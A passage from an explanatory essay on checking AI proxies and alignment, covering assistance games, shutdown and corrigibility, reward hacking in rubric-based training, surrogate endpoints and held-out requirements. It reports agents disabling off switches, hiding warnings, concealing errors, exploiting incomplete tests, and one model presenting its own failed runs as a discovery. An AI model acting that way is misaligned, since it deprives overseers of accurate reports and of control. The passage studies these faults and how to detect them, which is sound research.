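Real participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When a person broke one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero removed the rest.

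The comparison doesn't include an assistant trained on human preferences, a kind of training that Laidlaw and colleagues considered hard to apply here. A greater obstacle to using their method for financial reports is that it relies on a simulator that has every plan and can score each block against it. For language models, the researchers suggest that one model could play a person with a hidden task while another judges whether the assistant completed it, so the assistant would earn nothing by fooling the simulated person. But the judge's reading of the task description would itself be a proxy for what a real director wants.

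### Asking or acting

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies assistance games to language models without any training. Its system, REVOIR, generates several guesses about what the user wants and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates answers to a possible question and estimates how much they would improve its next action. It asks the question only if the value of asking, minus the burden on the user, is higher than the value of acting now.

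For example, suppose the agent is 70 per cent sure that the director wants a pending lawsuit on page one. The report is worth 0.9 if the agent guesses right and 0.5 if it guesses wrong. Its expected value is therefore 0.78 if the agent guesses and 0.9 if it asks first, so asking is worthwhile if the trouble of answering offsets less than 0.12 of the report's value to the director. If the director can send the report back for correction, a guess will need correcting 30 per cent of the time. Asking first is then worthwhile only if answering a question is less than 30 per cent as much trouble as getting a report corrected.

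In a simulated kitchen where users had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of those preferences when its prompt included examples of other users. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. In a separate test with ambiguous questions, once users could correct its answers, REVOIR was the only method that needed fewer clarifications in total, counting both questions and corrections. Ordinary reasoning models tended to ask fewer questions as they reasoned longer, apparently because they spent the effort improving an answer to the wrong question.

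All the users in these tests were simulated. REVOIR looks only one exchange ahead. It also uses a language model to estimate how well an action would satisfy each guess, so errors in that estimate remain.

### Wrong priors and overconfident agents

Under Bayes' rule, an agent that gives the truth a prior probability of zero can never learn it. In the off-switch example, suppose the agent's prior excludes the possibility that the action is harmful. Acting is then worth 1, and deferring to the person, who errs one time in five, is worth 0.8. The agent will therefore bypass the person and would interpret any attempt to stop it as a mistake. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructs scenarios in which programmers' errors in the reward model similarly remove the agent's incentive to obey a shutdown command.

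A broad prior helps, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) allows any space of true rewards, provided the agent has a prior over it and can approximately update that prior. But a broad prior still excludes the true reward if it is defined over the wrong features. If the robot's features were the red, green and blue values of each cell, probably no weighted sum of them would represent what Alice wants. Merker and colleagues' method of asking about neglected features has the same limit, because it starts from a list of candidate features.

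An agent can also be overconfident without ruling anything out. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot building one of two shapes from blocks. The person's shape now needs a block at the side. The other shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The robot assumes that the person acts as if alone and picks at random among equally good moves. If b is the robot's initial belief in the person's shape, a block at the side raises it to

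2b/(1 + b).

If b starts at 25 per cent, it rises only to 40 per cent, and the robot completes the other shape. Placing a block on top also leads to the other shape. Whenever b starts below one third, no move by the person can prevent the wrong result.

The problem disappears if the robot assumes that the person chooses moves partly for their effect on the robot. A block at the side then identifies the person's shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that this assumption makes a robot easier to steer even if its model of the person is inaccurate. Their guarantee covers only games in which a single action can reveal the goal.

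Shutdown guarantees in assistance games depend on strong assumptions. *Human Control* (2023) gives sufficient conditions, which include that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent knows everything the person has observed. The second condition fails if a director has read an email that the agent hasn't seen. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that an agent with another source of information might disable its off switch, consult that source and then decide whether to act.

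One reply is to make shutdown depend on fewer assumptions. Carey suggests seeking systems that obey as long as one small, verified module is correct, even if the prior is wrong. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) keeps the assistance game but sends the shutdown command as a separate signal, like an emergency stop, whose utility doesn't depend on the task. *The Veto Variable* (2026) discusses a proposal by Christiano to reward deference directly in training, which might make deference stable. These approaches lose some of the appeal of the off-switch result, in which the agent defers because its goal is to satisfy the person's preferences. That seems a reasonable tradeoff for a stop button, but the agent would still need another way to learn that, for example, the totals matter more than the layout.

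### The cost of inference

Exact solutions quickly become impractical, since even a one-step assistance game with 20 possible preferences and 10 actions for each player has 10^30 pairs of policies. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient algorithms with guarantees for repeated games of this kind. Over many rounds, the players' average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would earn. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP and NP, two classes of computational problems that most researchers believe to be different, are the same.

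This limit applies to the worst case, and AssistanceZero shows that a large game with enough structure can still yield a useful assistant. A bigger problem is that the positive result assumes that the assistant observes the true reward after every round, which the director's agent does not, and that the person also follows a learning algorithm.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains a coding assistant without inferring the goal. The assistant learns to bring people to the points where their decisions matter, which are identified as places where a language model is unsure what comes next. An assistant like this could fill in the routine parts of a report and leave the lawsuit to the director, but it would not judge whether report A is better than report D.

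### Interfering with what the person can observe

An agent that has the same objective as a person won't necessarily keep that person informed. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) defines an interfering action as one that gives the person a less informative signal about the state than some other available action would.

An example shows why an agent might hide a warning from its director. Suppose a warning appears while the agent is importing the ledger, and the agent is 95 per cent sure that it is harmless. Finishing the report is worth +1 if the agent is right and −2 if it is wrong, and stopping is worth 0. A director who saw the warning would always stop a faulty import, but would also stop a harmless one half the time. Showing the warning has an expected value of 0.95 × 0.5, or about 0.48. Hiding it has an expected value of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 2, or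 0.85, so the agent hides it.

Lang and colleagues' agent concealed errors to get better ratings, whereas this one hides the warning because it believes that doing so benefits the director. If only 60 per cent of such warnings are harmless, rather than the 95 per cent the agent estimates, hiding them is worth −0.2 and showing them 0.3. Letting the agent explain the warning would remove much of the reason to hide it, provided that the director believed the explanation and the agent's estimate was accurate.

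## Checking a proxy when the true utility cannot be seen

An agent can get the director's wishes wrong whether it maximises a fixed proxy or infers U* from evidence, so someone has to check the results. Regret, correlation and the other measures of the gap all require U*. In practice, people replace it with something they can observe, such as new ratings, a more expensive referee or an outcome that arrives months later. Each replacement is another proxy, and its reliability depends on how well the assumption connecting it to U* holds.

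### Fresh judgments by the stakeholder

Suppose the director rates 50 of the agent's reports, and the ratings correlate at 0.6 with the proxy's scores. Some of the mismatch arises because the director might rate the same report differently on another day. To measure how much, we can ask the director to rate the same reports again a month later. The correlation between the two sets of ratings is their reliability. If it is 0.64, then 64 per cent of the variation in the ratings reflects lasting differences between reports and 36 per cent is noise.

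Charles Spearman published a correction for this in 1904. Write each rating as T + e, where T is the average rating the director would give that report over many readings, and e is noise. If the noise is unrelated to the proxy, it doesn't change the covariance between the proxy and the ratings. It only makes the ratings more spread out than T, by a factor of 1/√0.64. Therefore

correlation with T = observed correlation/√reliability = 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.

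The proxy may be noisy too, but we shouldn't correct for its noise if the agent will use the noisy scores, because that noise is one of the faults we are looking for. With only 50 reports, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the corrected figure runs from about 0.48 to 0.94, even if we know the reliability exactly.

The correction estimates the proxy's correlation with T, which may differ from U*. Suppose the director skims every report both times, so that the ratings depend equally on the report's true worth and on its layout, and assume the two are unrelated. If each accounts for 32 per cent of the variation in the ratings, the reliability is again 0.64. A proxy that measures only layout would have an observed correlation of 0.57 with these ratings and a corrected one of 0.71, but no correlation with U*. Averaging four ratings of each report would raise the reliability to 0.88 without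 reducing this error. The director could expose the error by studying a few reports against the ledger.

Reliability also depends on how much the reports differ. After training, the agent's reports may be much alike. If the variance of the lasting differences between them falls to a quarter of what it was and the noise stays the same, reliability falls from 0.64 to 0.31. Checking the trained agent therefore requires new repeat ratings as well as new reports.

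The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of AI capability, but its staff, who are the stakeholders in this example, also grade models on tasks from their own jobs, such as designing graphics and planning research. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that these two models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, roughly tied on the index, but Fable averaged 82 per cent and Astra 65 per cent when staff graded their work. None of the six models in the test met the standard for an employee on any task.

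An earlier pair of models showed the opposite pattern in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, placed GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on the index, but both models averaged 65 per cent on Epoch's own work. That round had only 11 tasks, so a single result could move a model's average by up to 9 points.

A score of 65 per cent means that the work met 65 per cent of the criteria for a human employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a length limit so low that 22 per cent of runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a discovery about the models it was studying. An average over criteria can hide a mistake like this, just as the hospital rubric hid the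 wrong totals in report D.

Epoch also dropped a basic chart task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. This keeps the test informative, but the average now covers only work that is still hard for models.

### A more expensive referee

Experts can't grade every output of a training run. A cheaper option is to train with one automated checker and inspect the results with a better one. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, did this with medical and scientific questions. They used GRPO to train a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each question had its own rubric, and a language model, the training verifier, decided which criteria each answer met. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) applied the same rubrics to the same answers, but its judgments were not used in training.

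The main measure covers only criteria that, according to the training verifier, the policy has started to satisfy since the last check. It is the weighted share of these new credits that all three panel judges reject. Suppose the hospital agent has begun to earn 20 points for correct totals and 10 for actionable recommendations. If all three judges reject the first credit and accept the second, the share is 20/30, or 67 per cent.

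| Training verifier | Field | Agreement with the panel before training | New credits that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Medicine | 83% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Science | 76% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Medicine | 92% | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Science | 92% | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

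Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise under the weak verifier in medicine.

A rising share doesn't by itself prove that the policy is exploiting the verifier more. If chance produces 40 false new credits in every interval while genuine ones fall from 60 to 20 during training, the false share rises from 40 to 67 per cent. But in these runs, the weak verifier's scores kept climbing while the panel's levelled off, which constant noise can't explain. Scores on HealthBench, an outside medical benchmark, showed a similar pattern. Under the weak verifier, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then slipped to 0.277. Under the strong verifier, it reached 0.319 and stayed close to that.

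Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model describe the cause of each of the 53,447 false credits. In 36 per cent of cases, a verifier gave full credit for meeting part of a criterion. In 35 per cent, it credited something that the answer only implied, and in 29 per cent it accepted something that was only on a similar topic. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions. Splitting "totals match the source and the report explains every change" into two criteria might therefore help with either verifier.

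The panel can also be wrong. The researchers compared all the judges with human experts on about 3,200 criterion judgments in each field, using a score out of 100 that averages accuracy on passes and fails. The panel's members scored between 79 and 81, the strong verifier 80, and the weak one 76 in medicine and 75 in science. These scores support using the panel to check the weak verifier, but they don't show that the panel is more accurate than the strong one, so some of the 15 to 28 per cent may be the panel's mistakes. The experts judged answers by older models, and a trained policy may cause errors that those answers did not.

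In programming, researchers can check a proxy against a complete test suite. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, rewarded a model for passing an incomplete set of tests. Its pass rate on those tests rose to 0.86, but its pass rate on the full suite peaked at 0.49 and then fell to 0.12. At different stages of training, they also asked the model whether given programs were correct and whether the tests would accept them. The model's ability to distinguish the two predicted later exploitation, even while exploitation was still rare. Such questions could give early warning, provided the model answers honestly.

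### Separating a bad checker from an incomplete rubric

Comparing the verifier with the panel can't reveal a fault in the rubric, because both use the same one. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore also had the same three judges compare the trained model's answers with the original model's, first with the rubric and then without it. Any difference between these two verdicts must come from the instructions, since the judges and the answers are the same.

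In medicine, even when the model had been trained with the strong verifier, the judges' preference depended on whether they used the rubric. They preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of questions when they used it, but preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent when they did not. The table gives their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
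|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely explanation is that 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Less than 9 per cent rewarded avoiding errors and other undesirable content. Listing what an answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. During training, answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and included more false claims. The share of claims that were false was almost uncorrelated with success on the content criteria, so the extra errors seem to come from making more claims rather than making them less carefully.

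Even without a rubric, the judges had instructions to count false claims, to rank a short, accurate answer above a longer one with several errors, and to score conciseness as one of five qualities. A doctor who wants an exhaustive list to check might prefer the trained model. The result is strong evidence that the rubrics omitted something these judges were told to value, but no doctors or patients compared the answers. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration only once.

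The two faults need different remedies. If the checker accepts last year's totals, the hospital group needs a better checker. If the rubric doesn't mention the pending lawsuit, even a perfect checker will give full marks to a report that leaves it out, so the rubric needs a new criterion. A judge working without the rubric might notice the omission.

### A warning from the policy's own probabilities

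Running three large models at every stage of training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a measure that needs no judge, the "self-internalization gap". They show the policy the rubric and sample ten responses to each question. Then they calculate how probable the policy finds those same responses with and without the rubric:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average with the rubric.

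If the averages are −1.2 and −0.8, the gap is −0.4. The gap approaches zero when the policy would write roughly the same thing with or without seeing the rubric.

This works because the responses written with the rubric in view stayed good throughout training. In medicine, under the weak verifier, the panel scored them between 0.75 and 0.83, while the policy's ordinary responses never scored above 0.38. A gap moving towards zero therefore means the ordinary responses are becoming more like the good ones. If training starts to reward the verifier's mistakes, the policy drifts towards text it would not write with the rubric in view, and the gap either stops closing or widens.

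The measure correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97 over each run, and the two peaked within 100 training steps of each other. In medicine, stopping at the measure's peak lost at most 0.13 per cent in panel reward, while stopping at the peak of the weak verifier's score lost 0.45 to 1.81 per cent. The difference was small because panel reward declined only gradually after its peak.

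The gap can't detect an incomplete rubric, so a policy that has thoroughly learned a bad rubric will look excellent on this measure. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the gap kept closing until the end, although judges without the rubric preferred the original model.

### Outcomes that arrive later

The hospital group could wait to see whether lenders renew its loan after reading the report. Medical researchers have long faced a similar choice, because a trial that measures deaths may take years. They often use a surrogate endpoint instead, an earlier measurement such as blood pressure or tumour size that stands in for the outcome patients care about.

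In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for a valid surrogate. The surrogate must predict the true outcome, and once we know the surrogate, knowing which treatment the patient received must not improve the prediction, so that the surrogate reflects the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. A surrogate can correlate highly with the outcome and still fail the second condition.

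For the hospital reports, the surrogate could be the director's approval, and the treatment could be a newly trained agent. Suppose we could observe many similar hospital groups.

| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that the director approves | 60% | 90% |
| Loans renewed after an approved report | 90% | 70% |
| Loans renewed after an unapproved report | 50% | 50% |
| All loans renewed | 74% | 68% |

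With both agents, approved reports lead to more renewals. The new agent gets more approvals but fewer loan renewals. It may have learned to please directors by playing down risks that lenders later discover. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a surrogate that goes with better outcomes, yet makes the outcomes worse. Checking Prentice's criterion would have exposed the problem, because an approved report from the new agent predicts a lower chance of renewal than one from the old agent.

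A well-known medical case is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. People with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress the irregular beats. The trial compared two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but they also had other effects on the heart that this proxy did not measure.

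Applying Prentice's criterion requires data on the true outcome, at least for a while, and a surrogate that works for one drug may fail for the next. Researchers therefore also pool many trials to see whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. A developer could do the same with past versions of an agent. But past versions provide little reassurance if a new version finds a way of earning approval that none of them used.

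Outcomes are also slow and noisy. An 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall from 74 to 68 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, would require about 900 reports from each agent. A hospital group that writes one report a year can't collect that many, but a company that sells the agent to thousands of customers could. A renewed loan also doesn't prove that the report was good, since lenders may have renewed because interest rates fell or because the report misled them too.

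### Anchoring the measure to one clear signal

People give many weak signals of what they value, such as opening a report, forwarding it or spending an hour on it, but none of these equals U*. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) treat whether a user values an item as a latent variable and infer it from several observable ones. They applied this to Twitter notifications, using three days of data from millions of users, to estimate the probability that a user values a post given everything the user did with it.

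The designer can't estimate this probability from the data alone, because a record of clicks doesn't show which posts people valued. The method therefore needs an anchor, a behaviour whose meaning the designer is willing to assume. Milli and colleagues chose the "See less often" button and assumed that nobody who clicks it values the post.

A simplified calculation shows how the anchor gives meaning to the other signals. Suppose a user who doesn't value a post clicks the button with probability a. Among users who behaved in some particular way, let v be the share who valued the post and s the share who clicked the button. Only those who didn't value it can click, so

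s = a(1 − v), and therefore v = 1 − s/a.

If a is 4 per cent and only 0.2 per cent of users who replied to a post clicked the button, then 95 per cent of those who replied valued the post.

The full method makes three assumptions about the anchor:

- Whatever else users did, those who value a post and those who don't have different chances of clicking the button.
- No other behaviour in the model depends on the click.
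- A click on the button is equally strong evidence whatever the user did before it.

Milli and colleagues prove that these assumptions, together with the observed data and a few other probabilities, determine the probability of value for every combination of behaviours. But some of those probabilities are guesses. The researchers set the overall share of valued posts at one half. To estimate how people behave with posts they don't value, they used notifications that Twitter had sent at random and assumed that recipients valued none of them. They call this step heuristic and advise care. For example, if the ordinary algorithm had been selecting for clicks, its notifications would get more clicks than the random ones for reasons other than value.

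The results depended heavily on the assumed connections between behaviours. The simplest model treated all behaviours as independent given whether the user valued the post. The second added the steps that the app requires, such as opening a post before replying. The third also allowed for users being more likely to click "See less often" after opening or clicking on a post. The table gives the estimated probability that a user valued the post given each behaviour, against a prior of 0.5.

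| Behaviour | Simplest model | With required steps | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked on the notification | 0 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Watched the video | 0 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Stayed for more than 6 seconds | 0 | 0.26 | 0.80 |
| Replied | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.93 |

In the second model, clicking on a notification counts as evidence against its value. The formula shows how this can happen. Suppose s is 2.8 per cent, meaning that 2.8 per cent of users who clicked on a notification then chose "See less often". If a is 4 per cent, only 30 per cent of them valued the post. But people often need to look at a post before they can judge it, so those who looked are more likely to use the button. If a is 8 per cent for them, the formula gives 65 per cent. It can also give a negative probability, for example when s is 5 per cent and a is 4 per cent. This happened for most behaviours in the simplest model,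 and the negative values were replaced with zero. A negative probability clearly shows that the model is wrong, but a wrong answer of 30 per cent is more dangerous because it is plausible enough to go unnoticed.

Milli and colleagues added the last connections to the model after seeing implausible results. The data gave them good reason to, since users were more likely to click the button after opening a post. But because plausibility helped them choose the model, the plausibility of the final estimates is only weak evidence that the model is right.

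They therefore discuss five kinds of evidence that experts in educational and psychological testing use to judge a measure, although they tested only the third themselves. For the hospital agent, the questions would be:

- Content: do the recorded behaviours cover what matters? Downloads can't reveal whether the totals are right.
- Thought processes: do people act for the reasons we assume? Twitter users sometimes marked a post as a favourite to save it or to end a conversation, which makes that button a poor anchor.
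- Internal structure: do the signals relate to one another as expected?
- Other variables: does the measure agree with surveys or audits that it didn't use?
- Consequences: do complaints rise after the agent starts optimising the measure?

The last question matters most once optimisation starts, because the agent can weaken the anchor. Suppose the anchor is whether the director returns a report as wrong. An agent that hides its errors will have fewer reports returned, so the model's estimate of the reports' value will rise.

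### Requirements kept out of training

Developers could also split U* into many specific requirements, train on some and test on the rest. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua develop this idea as "Aligned-PAC learning". The name comes from the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) framework, which computer scientists use to study when success on sampled examples extends to new ones. They study when success on sampled requirements extends to new ones.

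Each requirement has three parts: a loss that measures failure, a distribution of cases, and a threshold for acceptable loss. One requirement for the hospital agent could be that, among groups with a pending lawsuit, no more than 2 per cent of reports omit it. The cases can come entirely from groups with lawsuits, however rare those are. The aim is to minimise

P(average loss on a requirement > its threshold),

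where the requirement is drawn at random from everything the stakeholder might reasonably demand. In a weighted rubric, an attractive layout can make up for wrong totals. Here it can't, because doing better than a threshold earns nothing.

The "mis-alignment gap" compares the average squared violation on all requirements with the average on those used in training. A simple way to estimate it is to draw new requirements, test the agent on several examples of each, and do the same for the training requirements. Under the theorem, an estimate within 0.1 of the true gap with 95 per cent confidence requires 3,506 new requirements and about 70,000 examples in total. An error of 0.1 is large on this scale, since an agent that exceeded every threshold by 0.3 would have an average squared violation of only 0.09. Reducing the error to 0.01 raises the number of new requirements to about 350,000.

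An estimator that combines many quick tests with a few thorough ones needs far fewer examples for a precise estimate, but the number still grows with the square of the precision. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that no method can avoid this growth in the worst case.

Checking only whether the agent passes every requirement takes much less testing. Suppose we draw 60 new requirements, test the agent on 35 examples of each, and accept it only if its average loss is within the threshold every time. An agent that exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 on over a tenth of all requirements will be accepted at most 5 per cent of the time. The formula 2 ln(1/δ)/ε gives the number of requirements, where ε is the tolerable share of violations and δ the chance of wrongly accepting the agent. However, the test also rejects many good agents. An agent whose true loss is exactly at a threshold will often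 fail by chance, so to pass reliably, its true loss must be somewhat below the threshold on nearly all 60 requirements.

These guarantees hold only if the developers finalise the agent before drawing the test requirements. If they retrain it after a failure and retest it on the same 60 requirements, those requirements have become part of training.

A larger problem is where the requirements come from. The theorems take the distribution of requirements as given, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how to choose one that represents what people want. In the medical rubrics from the earlier experiment, 90 per cent of the weight rewarded content. Criteria set aside from the same source would mostly reward content too, so a bloated answer could pass them all. An AI system could propose requirements, but it may share the agent's blind spots. The hospital group would do better to have a lender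 or an auditor write the test requirements than to leave them to the author of the training rubric.

The paper also gives a training method that repeatedly puts more weight on the requirements an agent is failing. If a single model can meet every requirement by a margin, and training is good enough at each step, the resulting mixture of models meets all the training requirements on average. It remains an open problem how many requirements the agent has to train on before it also meets unseen ones.

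### Checks before and after optimisation

A good measure for checking an agent may be a poor one to train it on. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) trained a system to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, counting a missed case as 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Training with this weighting gave worse results, measured by the same weighting, than ordinary training followed by an adjustment to the predictions. They suggest that the heavy weight pushes all the predictions towards pneumonia, so the system gains less from learning to distinguish the uncertain cases. Developers should therefore compare training methods on the stakeholder's measure rather than assume that training on that measure will score best.

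Before training, developers can also test whether the proxy ranks outputs correctly, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did with a simulated true reward. The hospital group would have to use the director's careful judgments of a small set of reports instead, and should deliberately include some bad reports in the set.

| Before optimisation | Sign of trouble | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Have the stakeholder rate some outputs twice, quickly and then after a full review | The full review reverses the order | Quick ratings measure appearance |
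| Plant known errors, such as last year's totals, among the outputs to rank | The proxy ranks a planted error highly | Wrong weights, a missing criterion or a weak checker |
| Compare the checker with a better referee on each criterion | The checker passes what the referee rejects | Checker error |
| Ask judges to comment without seeing the rubric | Their objections match no criterion | Incomplete rubric |
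| Have someone else write requirements for later testing | They closely resemble the training rubric | Shared blind spots |
| Record later outcomes under the existing policy | Too few cases to detect a change | The outcome can't serve as a check yet |

| During and after optimisation | Sign of trouble | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Have the referee score new outputs at regular intervals | The proxy score rises while the referee's falls | Return to the version the referee scored highest |
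| Inspect the criteria that the agent has just begun to meet | The referee rejects a growing share | Repair the checker or split compound criteria |
| Compare with the original policy, without the rubric or labels | Judges prefer the original | Add the missing criteria and penalties |
| Test on the requirements kept out of training | The agent passes only the training requirements | Retrain, then test on new requirements |
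| Collect new careful ratings and repeat some of them | The corrected correlation with the proxy has fallen | Refit the proxy on current outputs |
| Compare later outcomes at the same proxy score | Outcomes are worse than under the old policy | Stop using the score as a surrogate |
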